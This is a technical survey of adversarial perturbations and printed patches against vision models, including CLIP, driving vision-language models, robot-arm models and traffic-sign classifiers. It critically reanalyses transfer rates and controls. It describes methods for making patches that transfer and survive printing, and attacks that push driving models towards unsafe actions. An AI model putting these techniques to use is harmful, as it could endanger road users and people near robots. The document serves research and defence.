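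Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, closed most of the gap to methods that use data. They noticed that the network classifies different regions of a half-finished pattern as different objects, so they cut out random regions, enlarged them and used them as training images in place of photographs. Their white-box fooling ratios were 96.3% on VGG-16, 94.7% on VGG-19, 85.7% on ResNet-152 and 81.4% on GoogLeNet.

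Their patterns often transferred better than those made with real photographs. A pattern made for ResNet-152 fooled AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet on 78% of images on average, compared with 69% for SGA's pattern. Patterns made from photographs may fit the surrogate network too closely, which would also explain why they fool the surrogate itself more often.

The fooling ratios of older data-free methods again depend on who ran the test. The 2018 paper that supplied the noise baseline reports 63.1% on VGG-16 and 71.4% on GoogLeNet for its own method. For the same method, Lee and colleagues report 90.0% and 45.9%, respectively.

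### Vision transformers and newer targets

Vision transformers resist universal perturbations somewhat better than convolutional networks, but the difference is small when the attack is strong. Ye and colleagues fooled DeiT-tiny on 92.5% of images, DeiT-small on 83.5% and DeiT-base on 85.6%, compared with about 96% for ResNet-50. An earlier attack had reached only 69.3% on DeiT-base. Gu and colleagues found the opposite with patches, where a single 16×16 square fooled DeiT-small much more easily than ResNet-50. The two comparisons also differ in training, since only Gu and colleagues trained both networks the same way.

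Transfer between the two families is lopsided. These are the fooling ratios of FG-UAP patterns:

| Pattern made for | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | DeiT-small | DeiT-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.4% | 53.0% | 45.8% | 18.8% | 13.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 76.1% | 91.5% | 49.0% | 22.0% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 86.1% | 65.4% | 95.5% | 18.5% | 14.4% |
| DeiT-small | 53.4% | 39.9% | 29.9% | 83.5% | 21.4% |
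| DeiT-base | 56.7% | 43.1% | 32.7% | 32.8% | 85.6% |

Patterns made for convolutional networks barely affect DeiT-base. Random noise could account for most of a 14% fooling ratio on DeiT-base, since it flips 8–13% of labels on the convolutional networks, but the comparison has no noise baseline for transformers. Patterns made for transformers transfer better to convolutional networks. With DM-UAP, Zhang and colleagues raised the average fooling ratio of a pattern made for ViT-B to 54.6% over five convolutional networks.

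Since 2025, much of the work has moved from ImageNet classifiers to models that combine images and text. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) made patterns that transfer across many versions of CLIP and to models that caption images or answer questions about them. The patterns could change each pixel value by at most 12 levels. The largest attack uses 16 of its 64 surrogate networks at each step, favouring those that the pattern has so far failed to fool and those that have rarely been tried. This focuses training on the pattern's weak points and takes less computation than running all 64.

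CLIP can also serve as the surrogate for attacks on ordinary classifiers. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, computed a targeted universal perturbation on one public CLIP model, using the class names and a public image collection unrelated to the target classifier's training data. The attack required neither queries to the classifier nor access to its training images. In the best case, an ImageNet classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to 85.1% of images, which is a target success rate rather than a fooling ratio.

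Two papers from 2026 extend universal perturbations to models that take several images at once. *LAMP* attacks vision-language models with a perturbation limit of 12 levels and reports that perturbing two of the images works much better than perturbing one, but perturbing more than two adds little. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* applies universal perturbations to a transformer for 3D vision. It cites several studies in which patterns designed for convolutional networks worked poorly on transformers.

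## Why patches transfer to some networks and fail on others

An attacker who cannot compute the victim network's gradients or send it thousands of queries can make a patch using another network, called a surrogate, and try it on the victim. The results range from near-complete success to no measurable effect. Universal perturbations, which can alter the whole image, also transfer unevenly between VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet, but a patch is more limited because it can influence the victim only through one small region.

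### What the surrogate and the victim must have in common

In the worked gradient step, the attacker changed the patch's four pixels by +0.4, −0.3, +0.5 and 0. Suppose the attacker gives the same image with that patch to two other networks, and that the toaster logit starts 4 below the cat logit on all three networks. Each slope is the rate at which the toaster logit rises relative to the cat logit as that pixel gets brighter.

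| Network | A | B | C | D | Toaster's gain on cat | Toaster's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | +4 | −3 | +6 | 0 | 1.6 + 0.9 + 3.0 = 5.5 | +1.5 |
| Victim 1 | +3 | −2 | +1 | +5 | 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.3 | −1.7 |
| Victim 2 | −4 | +1 | +2 | +3 | −1.6 − 0.3 + 1.0 = −0.9 | −4.9 |

The patch fools only the surrogate. It makes "toaster" more likely on victim 1, but not enough to fool it, and less likely on victim 2. Brightening pixel D would easily fool victim 1, but the surrogate's gradients don't reveal this.

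For a patch to transfer, both networks have to respond similarly to the finished pattern. Similar gradients on the clean image don't guarantee this, because in real networks the gradients depend on the pixel values, which a patch changes greatly.

### How an ensemble selects shared patterns

An attacker can improve the odds by making the patch on several surrogates at once. Pintor and colleagues minimise the average of a double sum:

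loss = Σ over networks m, Σ over images j of −log Pr_m(target | image j with the patch)

Suppose one change to a patch raises the target class's score, averaged over random rotations and shifts, by 6 on network A but lowers it by 2 on B and by 1 on C. Another change raises the score by 2, 3 and 2. An attacker who has only network A would choose the first change. An attacker who adds up the scores from all three would choose the second, which raises the total by 7 instead of 3. A pattern that works on three separately trained networks is more likely to work on a fourth than one that works on A alone, just as a pattern that works on many images is more likely to work on a new one.

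The logarithm also gives more weight to the network that is hardest to fool, just as it gives more weight to the placements where a patch works worst.

Pintor and colleagues used AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet, a convolutional network designed to have few weights. They trained ten patches, with targets such as "banana", "sock" and "cellular phone", on 20 images for 5,000 passes. They rotated the patches by up to 22.5 degrees and shifted them by up to 68 pixels from the centre, but kept their size at 50×50 pixels.

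### ImageNet-Patch on other networks

They then tested the patches on 127 networks and gave detailed figures for 15, averaged over the ten patches and 5,000 validation images. The last two columns are target success rates, which show how often the target class ranked first and how often it ranked in the top ten.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch | Target first | Target in top ten |
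|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (surrogate) | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% | 61.3% |
| ResNet18 (surrogate) | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% | 83.9% |
| SqueezeNet (surrogate) | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% | 92.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% | 48.2% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% | 42.6% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, no. 1 | 62.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
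| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, no. 2 | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, no. 3 | 53.5% | 38.5% | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| Built for shift invariance | 56.6% | 19.1% | 9.3% | 33.0% |
| Trained for robustness to corruptions | 76.9% | 63.2% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| Trained for spatial robustness | 68.4% | 49.5% | 3.6% | 23.2% |
| Trained on more data, no. 1 | 81.3% | 72.6% | 2.9% | 32.8% |
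| Trained on more data, no. 2 | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Trained on more data, no. 3 | 73.5% | 50.7% | 10.4% | 49.1% |

Even among the surrogates, the target success rate ranges from 25.6% to 61.0%. The patches are a compromise across these networks, and they were evidently least effective at making AlexNet predict the target class, although its accuracy still collapsed.

GoogLeNet behaves like victim 1 in the example. Both of its target success rates are far above chance (about 0.1% and 1%), so the patches greatly raise the target's score, but usually not enough for the attack to succeed. MobileNet's 1.7% is also above chance. The adversarially trained networks hardly respond to the target pattern.

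The shift-invariant network lost 37.5 points, far more than any other network outside the ensemble. Its clean accuracy is within half a point of AlexNet's, so it may be a modified AlexNet and therefore closely related to a surrogate.

### How much of the loss is occlusion?

GoogLeNet's accuracy fell by 22.8 points. Images that received the target label account for at most 9.0 of those points, so images that received some other wrong label account for at least 13.8. The pattern may have lowered the true class's score on those other images, or the square may have hidden part of the object.

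Pintor and colleagues report their random-patch results only as charts. But since accuracy under those patches closely follows clean accuracy, networks with similar clean accuracy should lose about the same amount to a meaningless square. Four networks in the table have clean accuracies between 68.4% and 69.7%, and they lost very different amounts:

| Network | Accuracy lost | Minimum due to the pattern |
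|---|---|---|
| Trained for spatial robustness | 18.9 points | 0 |
| GoogLeNet | 22.8 points | 3.9 points |
| Inception v3 | 28.4 points | 9.5 points |
| ResNet18 (surrogate) | 40.8 points | 21.9 points |

The last column assumes that a random square would cause the same loss in all four networks and that the pattern did not help any of them. If so, occlusion accounts for at most 18.9 points, the smallest loss. The real share is probably much lower, since Chen and colleagues' white squares, which covered about 3% of the image, fooled ResNet-152 on only 1.3% of images. A busy random square would presumably fool it more often than a white one.

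This argument has little bearing on the adversarially trained networks. They kept more accuracy than expected from the general trend, and occlusion may still explain the accuracy they lost.

Kimhi and colleagues tested three of the same patches on other networks. The table shows clean-correct success rates at random positions.

| Patch | Size | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, adversarially trained |
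|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 50×50 | 57% | 48% | 39% | 36% |
| Electric guitar | 50×50 | 44% | 48% | 32% | 24% |
| Typewriter keyboard | 50×50 | 43% | 47% | 33% | 21% |
| Plate | 25×25 | 22% | 35% | 19% | 11% |
| Electric guitar | 25×25 | 25% | 33% | 19% | 9% |
| Typewriter keyboard | 25×25 | 23% | 33% | 18% | 10% |

The surrogate architectures included ResNet-18 but not MobileNet-V2, yet MobileNet-V2 was easier to fool in five of the six rows. At half width, a size the patches were never optimised for, it was easier to fool with all three patches. Much of the untargeted success on MobileNet-V2 may therefore come from a sensitivity to any busy square rather than from transfer.

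### The normalised transfer rate

The normalised rate divides a transferred patch's success rate by that of a patch made directly on the victim. A second version divides by the same patch's success on its own surrogate:

transfer rate = success on the victim / success on the surrogate

Either version can make a weak attack look good. Here are three invented patches, scored with the second version:

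| Patch | On the surrogate | On the victim | Transfer rate | After subtracting the grey square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 54% | 0.60 | 46 / 82 = 0.56 |
| Weak | 12% | 9% | 0.75 | 1 / 4 = 0.25 |
| Grey square | 8% | 8% | 1.00 | – |

The weak patch scores higher than the strong one, and the grey square gets a perfect score because it has equally little effect on every network. The first version can also give a misleadingly high score. If the tester stops the direct attack early, at a fooling rate of only 20%, a transferred patch with a rate of 18% scores 0.9. Subtracting the control's fooling rate from both rates removes most of the distortion, but a ratio of two small differences is very noisy.

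Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, used the second version. They tested three models that take road images and recommend an action in words. In a driving simulator, they put a patch on a bus shelter near a crosswalk and counted how often the model recommended an unsafe action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian.

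| Patch made for | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The paper reports transfer rates of 0.73 to 0.91. It classes the vision encoders of Dolphins and LeapVAD as CLIP-based and concludes that the two models share weaknesses, while OmniDrive's different encoder partly protects it.

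That conclusion depends on an inconsistency in how the rate is calculated. For LeapVAD's patch on OmniDrive, the formula gives 72.1/71.7, or 1.01, but the paper reports 0.85, which is 72.1/84.4. That cell uses the first version of the rate, while the other five use the second. If all six cells use the second version, OmniDrive has the highest average incoming rate (0.89, against 0.82 for Dolphins and 0.81 for LeapVAD), and the strongest exchange is between OmniDrive and LeapVAD. The highway test has the same inconsistency.

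Each rate also comes from only five simulated drives of 8 to 12 frames, so differences of a few points mean little. The researchers measured how often the models gave unsafe advice with no patch, but not with a random or blank poster.

Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, included both controls. They attacked models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Developers usually build such a model by fine-tuning a public vision-language model, so the attacker can use that ancestor as the surrogate. The patches covered 5% of the image at random positions, and the researchers measured how often the robot completed its task in simulation. The victim here is OpenVLA, which descends from Prismatic-7B.

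| Patch | Tasks completed | Drop | Drop relative to Prismatic's | Same, after subtracting random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | – | – | – |
| Blank grey | 48.2% | 20.6 points | 0.58 | – |
| Random noise | 49.0% | 19.8 points | 0.56 | 0 |
| Made on Prismatic-7B | 33.2% | 35.6 points | 1 | 1 |
| Made on LLaVA-1.5 | 43.8% | 25.0 points | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Made on PaliGemma | 48.7% | 20.0 points | 0.56 | 0.02 |

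The PaliGemma patch seems to keep more than half of the effect until the control is included, and then almost none remains. The blank patch did slightly more harm than the PaliGemma patch.

### Inherited weights

OpenVLA started with Prismatic's trained weights as well as its design, so it probably kept many of the same responses to particular patterns. Patches made on Prismatic also worked on UniVLA, another model descended from it. They cut UniVLA's task completion rate from 93.1% to 46.0%, while random noise cut it to 67.6%. The images used to make the patches mattered much less. OpenVLA's rate was 32.9% with real-world robot images and 33.2% with simulator images.

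It is less clear which inherited part matters most. LLaVA has the same language model as OpenVLA but a different vision encoder, and its patches did much worse than Prismatic's. Pang and colleagues take this as evidence that sharing the language model is not enough. PaliGemma has a different language model, and its patches did worse still, even though its vision encoder is related to one of the two that Prismatic combines. Sharing only some of the model's components may not help patches transfer much.

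Patches can also fail to transfer between related models. The robot model π0.5 descends from PaliGemma, yet patches made on PaliGemma lowered its task success only from 96.6% to 93.6%, and random noise lowered it to 94.6%. Pang and colleagues offer two reasons: fine-tuning changed a large share of the weights, and the model refines each movement over several steps, which could smooth out a disturbance. They didn't test the two separately. A patch made by directly attacking the actions of OpenVLA, a model from the other family, lowered π0.5's success to 87.7%, so the kind of attack can matter more than whether the models are related.

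### Shared designs and shared training data

Networks can also share a design and training images without sharing any trained weights. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) tested patches on seven segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. They made one patch for each network and tried every patch on all seven. All the networks were trained on the same street photographs, and three of them, the PIDNets, are different sizes of one design.

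The patches measured 200×200 pixels, or 1.9% of the image. The scores measure how well the predicted regions match the true ones, and 100% is a perfect match. The last column gives each network's lowest score under another network's patch.

| Network | Random patch | Its own patch | Most harmful other patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 90.0% | 79.1% | 89.8% |
| PIDNet-M | 86.2% | 73.2% | 86.1% |
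| PIDNet-S | 86.5% | 77.9% | 86.3% |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.4% | 29.9% | 68.4% |
| SegFormer (a transformer) | 81.2% | 44.9% | 81.0% |

No patch lowered another network's score more than about 0.2 points below the random-patch score. Sharing a design and training images was not enough for patches to transfer here, even within one family. On ImageNet-Patch, target success rates also ranged from 0.3% to 61.0% among networks trained on the same photographs. One of the networks trained on much larger collections lost as many points as GoogLeNet, so different training data did not protect it.

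The segmentation test was a hard test of transfer because Shekhar and colleagues optimised each patch on a single surrogate and always placed it upright at the centre of the image at the same size. They varied only the photographs during optimisation, so nothing prevented the patch from depending on exact pixel alignment.

There is little evidence on whether patches transfer between convolutional networks and transformers. *Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates from 40.04% to 99.97% on four transformers that decide whether an image shows a person, including 65.17% on DINOv3. It presents these results as transfer from convolutional detectors, but its method section describes optimising patches on the transformers, with between 3,024 and 5,328 steps depending on the model. The technique, rather than the finished patches, seems to have carried over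 from convolutional detectors. In the paper's only example of a patch shown on a second network, a patch made for one transformer lowered another's "person" probability from 99% to 30%.

The patches also covered 30% to 60% of the image, so even a blank square could have hidden many of the people. Cools and colleagues leave the comparison with random noise to later work. Their success rate counts every missed person, including those the network misses without a patch. For DINOv3, two of the paper's tables give different rates of misses without a patch, 6% and 31%.

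The evidence on transfer is clearer for whole-image perturbations. Huang and colleagues made perturbations on single CLIP encoders and found that those made on transformers also worked on convolutional encoders, but those made on convolutional encoders did poorly on transformers. Universal perturbations for ordinary ImageNet classifiers show the same imbalance. It isn't certain that patches share it, and in the segmentation test they failed to transfer in either direction.

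### Overfitting to the surrogate

The segmentation results suggest that an unconstrained search picks up quirks of one set of weights. Other patch results fit this. The universal patches that Croce and colleagues made on surrogate networks hardly ever worked on VGG or ResNet. Brown and colleagues' patch did work on VGG19, which they had held out, but their patch was much larger, and one of its four surrogates was VGG16, which has a very similar architecture.

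If overfitting to the surrogate models limits transfer, using more surrogates should help. Huang and colleagues drew on 16, 32 or 64 CLIP encoders to make their attacks, then tested the attacks on nine others. They measured success rate as the share of a model's clean accuracy lost under attack, averaged over eight image datasets.

| Surrogates available | Whole-image pattern, at most 12 levels | Patch | Penalty per covered pixel |
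|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | – | – |
| 16 | 69.2% | 49.9% | 0.00003 |
| 32 | 73.6% | 55.9% | 0.00002 |
| 64 | 75.6% | 96.0% | 0.00001 |

With the size limit on whole-image patterns held fixed, increasing the number of surrogates from one to 16 added about 21 points, and increasing it from 16 to 64 added only 6. The choice of photographs made little difference, as with Pang and colleagues' patches. Replacing ImageNet with another collection lowered the 16-surrogate result from 69.2% to 65.4%.

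The patch column looks more dramatic but is harder to interpret. The attack chooses the patch's outline, with a penalty for every pixel covered, and Huang and colleagues lowered that penalty as they added surrogates. Covering 5% of a 224×224 image at the highest setting adds a penalty of 0.075, the same as covering 15% at the lowest. The jump from 55.9% to 96.0% could therefore come largely from a bigger patch. The mask can also be partly transparent, so the result need not be a patch in the strict sense.

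Still, the 49.9% result with 16 surrogates shows that one pattern can disturb many CLIP encoders that were not used to make it, even though the nine victims differ in design and training data. Huang and colleagues also tested two CLIP encoders adversarially trained against faint perturbations, and found that patches worked better against them than faint patterns did.

Attacks may transfer better when the surrogate, the network they are made on, is adversarially trained. *VEAttack* (2025) tested a whole-image attack made on a CLIP encoder against ALBEF, another model that matches images with text. Using an adversarially trained CLIP encoder instead raised the attack's success rate from 16.6% to 35.4% on text retrieval and from 32.2% to 48.8% on image retrieval. A plausible reason is that adversarial training removes a network's sensitivity to faint details that other networks ignore, so the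 attack has to change features that other networks also use. Repeating the experiment with patches would help test the overfitting explanation.

### Patterns that resemble the target

Any classifier that can identify bananas must respond to some of their visual features, so a patch that contains those features should work on many networks, however they were built. Universal patches often contain recognisable pieces of the target object, and the high top-ten rates on GoogLeNet and Inception v3 fit this explanation.

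The ImageNet-Patch patches put the target class in the top ten predictions of adversarially trained networks on only 3% to 5% of images. These networks recognise bananas in photographs, so they should have responded more strongly if the patches were simply good pictures of their targets. The patches probably combine some real features of the target with fine detail that only ordinary networks respond to.

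Some newer attacks deliberately aim for shared features. *PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) attacks general multimodal models that are given driving scenes. It generates a picture of the target, such as a stop sign, then optimises a patch so that several public image encoders represent the patched scene and the target picture similarly. The attack also adjusts the patch's shape and position for each scene. Every random crop used in the optimisation must include the patch, because a crop without it gives no gradient.

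The table shows target success rates for "stop sign" on 992 scenes, none of which originally contained one. FOA-Attack is an earlier feature-matching method.

| Model | Two older patch methods | FOA-Attack | PhysPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5%, 1.9% | 34.3% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.1%, 0.3% | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.3%, 0.6% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 5.0%, 8.8% | 30.9% | 38.4% |
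| Llama-3.2-90B | 2.0%, 2.4% | 33.1% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.3%, 1.5% | 14.4% | 15.4% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may respond differently. FOA-Attack already achieved most of the improvement over the older patch methods, so feature matching probably matters more than the new way of placing the patch.

A patch optimised to resemble a stop sign may look enough like one that "stop sign" is a fair description of the scene. Guo and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a photograph of the target as a control, so it can't show how much more effective their patch is than a picture of a stop sign in the same place.

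## Printed patches in front of a camera

Most of the experiments so far gave the network patches as digital files. With a printed sticker, the printer, lighting and camera each change the patch's pixels before the image reaches the network.

### From the file to the classifier

A printer can reproduce only part of a screen's colour range, and it gets many of those colours slightly wrong. In the 2016 study of printed eyeglass frames, the difference between the file and a scan of the print averaged 22.9 brightness steps out of 255. That is more than twice the usual limit of 10 steps for universal perturbations, so a faint pattern can disappear when printed. An optimised patch can use the full range from black to white, and much of that contrast remains after printing.

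Lighting changes the whole patch. Suppose a patch has stripes with values of 0.1 and 0.9. In half the light, the camera records 0.05 and 0.45, so the contrast drops from 0.8 to 0.4. Glare that adds 0.3 everywhere turns the stripes into 0.4 and 1.0, not 1.2, because the camera cannot record values above 1.

Distance shrinks the patch. Take a 10 cm sticker, a camera with a 60° field of view and a square image that software reduces to 224×224 pixels:

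| Distance | Width of the sticker | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 39 pixels | 3.0% |
| 1 m | 19 pixels | 0.75% |
| 2 m | 10 pixels | 0.19% |

In Chen and colleagues' digital tests, success dropped sharply when patches covered less than 2% of the image, even though they made a new patch for each size. A sticker has to work at all these sizes with the same pattern.

A flat patch appears narrower as the camera moves to the side. It appears half as wide from 60° to the side as from the front, and about a third as wide from 70°.

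Blur and resizing merge neighbouring pixels, which destroys fine detail first. If each pair of pixels is averaged into one, a row of 1, 0, 1, 0 becomes 0.5, 0.5, which is plain grey, while a row of 1, 1, 0, 0 becomes 1, 0 and keeps its full contrast.

Systems that read road signs often crop the image around the sign and resize the crop before classifying it. A sticker on the sign then fills about the same share of the crop at any distance, though with less detail from far away. An inaccurate crop shifts the sticker's position in the classifier's input, which can make a patch designed for one exact position much less effective.

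### Making a patch printable

Attackers can allow for these changes while computing the patch. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, added a penalty for unprintable colours, which they took from the eyeglass study:

non-printability score = Σ over patch colours p̂ of ( Π over printable colours p' of |p̂ − p'| )

For each colour in the patch, the formula multiplies its distances from all the printable colours. One exact match makes the product zero. Suppose a printer can produce only the greys 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9:

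| Patch value | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.024 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.045 |

To find out which colours were printable, the eyeglass researchers printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the result to 30 colours. They also corrected for consistent printing errors. If a printer turns a colour value of 0.9 into 0.8, an attacker who wants 0.8 on paper puts 0.9 in the file.

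A second penalty, called total variation, discourages sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. For a single row of pixels, it is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours. The row 1, 0, 1, 0 scores 3 and the row 1, 1, 0, 0 scores 1, so the penalty favours the second row, whose pattern survives blurring.

The third measure is expectation over transformation, which optimises the patch over simulated changes in brightness, contrast, size and angle. Eykholt and colleagues thought simulated changes might miss some physical effects, so they also optimised over real photographs of a sign taken from different distances and angles and in different light.

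All these measures restrict the search, so a printable patch will usually do somewhat worse as a file than an unrestricted one.

### The banana and the toaster

Brown and colleagues made their 2017 patch without a penalty for unprintable colours and printed it on a standard colour printer. They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16 gave "banana" a probability of 97%. After they laid the printed patch on the table, VGG16 gave "toaster" a probability of 99%. This was a white-box test, because VGG16 was one of the five networks they had used to make the patch.

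The demonstration did not include a success rate or a blank sticker for comparison. Still, an arbitrary object on the table would be very unlikely to make the classifier assign 99% confidence to the one label out of 1,000 that the researchers had chosen.

Brown and colleagues also tested the patch on Demitasse, an image-recognition app for phones that they had not used in making the patch. The patch had some effect, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the image. They suggest that this may be because they made the patch without a printability penalty. That is unlikely to be the main reason, because the patch worked on VGG16 without the penalty. The app's unfamiliar network is a simpler explanation, although printing errors could matter more for a patch that barely transfers.

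"Adversarial Patch" recommends keeping the sticker within 20 degrees of upright for the best results. This is close to the 22.5 degrees of rotation that the paper's program applied during optimisation.

### Simulated angles and distances

*Patch Attack Invariance* (Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina, 2021) measured how well patches still work when the viewpoint changes. The researchers made patches for 15 target labels on a ResNet-50, five easy, five medium and five hard. They warped the patches to look as they would to a camera in various positions, then inserted them into ImageNet photographs. The test was entirely digital and did not model lighting or colour changes.

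The table gives the target success rate averaged over the whole tested range of angles or distances. The distance units are arbitrary.

| What varies | Range during optimisation | Easy targets | Medium targets | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning away from the camera | None | 34% | 26% | 6% |
| Turning away from the camera | Up to 60° either way | 52% | 47% | 7% |
| Rotation, like a clock hand | None | 8% | 6% | 1% |
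| Rotation, like a clock hand | Any angle | 81% | 49% | 2% |
| Distance | Always 7 units | 31% | 22% | 4% |
| Distance | 4 to 10 units | 67% | 57% | 20% |

Success dropped steeply when the patch was turned about 60° away from the camera and was almost zero by 70°, even for patches optimised over the widest range of angles. The test angles ran from edge-on on one side to edge-on on the other, so a patch that always worked up to 60° and never beyond would average 67% success. The 52% for easy targets is therefore closer to the practical maximum than a comparison with 100% suggests.

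Rotation had no such cutoff, but its effect depended on how the patch was optimised. Patches for easy and medium targets that Lennon and colleagues optimised only in the upright position worked almost every time when upright but failed after a slight rotation. Optimising over all rotations gave medium targets a lower peak but a success rate of 40% to 80% at every angle. An attacker who knows that a sticker will hang straight therefore does better to optimise only for the upright position.

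Printed patches may fail earlier in reality than in the simulation. Yuan and Zhang's almost never worked when the camera was less than a metre away and more than 45° to the side.

### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues attacked two small classifiers for road signs. LISA-CNN recognised 17 common American signs with 91% accuracy, and GTSRB-CNN recognised German signs plus the American stop sign with 95.7% accuracy. They had full access to both classifiers and tried to make them misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

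The researchers photographed the altered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60° to the side. They then filmed it from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour, starting about 250 feet away, and ran the network on every tenth frame. An image counted as a success only if the network classified the altered sign as the chosen speed limit and classified the unaltered sign correctly under matching conditions.

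| Change to the stop sign | Network | 15 fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The poster alters the whole sign, so it is not a patch. The other attacks use several separate pieces. With 15 photographs, the difference between 80% and 100% is three images.

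Surprisingly, the graffiti stickers worked in all seven photographs taken from 15 feet or more but in only one of the five taken from 5 feet. Cropping probably helps explain why distance did so little harm, since it kept the stickers at about the same share of the input. The steepest angles occurred only at 5 feet, so the test cannot fully separate the effects of angle and distance, but the stickers also failed from straight ahead at 5 feet.

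Manual cropping also made the attack look more effective. Eykholt and colleagues cropped every image by hand to match the clean images used for the attack. When they cropped the images of the black and white stickers semi-randomly, the average target success rate was 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The networks still gave some wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, respectively, so the attack remained dangerous but produced the target label less reliably.

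Eykholt and colleagues tested single stickers on household objects, which are more like the patches in other research. Inception v3 classified a microwave with a sticker on it as a phone in nine of ten photographs. With a sticker on a coffee mug, the network ranked the target label "cash machine" first in all eight photographs taken from up to 20 inches away, but in only two of the six taken from further away. It mislabelled the mug in all 14.

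### Patches around the edge of a sign

Stickers across the middle of a sign are easy to notice, so Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, moved the attack to a thin ring along the sign's edge. The ring was 4% as wide as the image and covered less than 10% of its pixels on average. They used a generator network to match the ring to the sign's own colours and texture. Ji and colleagues discouraged pixel values below 32 or above 223 out of 255, which printers reproduce poorly, and averaged each step over four random changes of angle, size, brightness and contrast.

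The attack's test set was 265 images of Chinese road signs that all four classifiers recognised correctly, and any wrong label counted as a success. In digital form, the rings fooled the networks they were made for on 80% to 92% of images at the best point in the optimisation, including 84.1% for a version of GTSRB-CNN.

For the physical test, they printed whole signs with the rings on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone in daylight, from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and up to 15° to the side. The classifiers recognised all the clean prints. The rings had been made for GTSRB-CNN:

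| Network | Success with printed rings |
|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN | 78.3% |
| ResNet50 | 51.7% |
| ResNet18 | 46.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 43.3% |

Printing probably lowered the success rate on GTSRB-CNN by about 20 points, more than the six-point gap between the digital rate of 84.1% and the printed rate of 78.3%. The printed signs seem to come from a set that had already fooled the network as files, so the digital rate on that set would be close to 100%.

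The viewing conditions also favoured the attack. A sign on A4 paper is at most 21 cm wide, so from 1.5 metres it looks about as large as a 76 cm stop sign from 5.4 metres. The attack succeeded less often as distance increased, even within this range, while the viewing angle made little difference. The test had no plain ring as a control, so covering the sign's border could have caused some of the errors.

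### Tests on commercial cars

The classifiers in these experiments received images already cropped to the sign. A car's vision system must first find the sign, and it processes many images of it as the car approaches. *ShapeShifter* (2018) attacked a detector, which both locates and classifies objects. In a parking lot, the researchers drove past a real stop sign and a printed, altered one side by side. The detector always recognised the real sign but never recognised the altered one as a stop sign. In tests from fixed positions, however, it recognised some of the altered signs as stop signs in several views.

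*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports what it calls the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The researchers altered and printed speed limit signs without access to the car's network, and the car consistently misread them in real driving. They tested one commercial system.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested published attacks meant to hide traffic signs from four commercial cars. Two of the 30 combinations tested worked (6.67%), compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car.

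The researchers mainly attribute this to a design they call spatial memorization. Once a car has recognised a sign, it stores the sign until it has driven past. An attack that hides a sign therefore fails if the car recognises the sign in even one frame.

Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in any one frame, and a car examines 20 frames. If the frames were independent, the attack would hide the sign in all 20 only 0.9^20 = 12% of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real figure would probably be higher, but it could still be far below 90%. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit in 84.8% of frames, which likewise might not be enough if the car read "stop" in any of the others.

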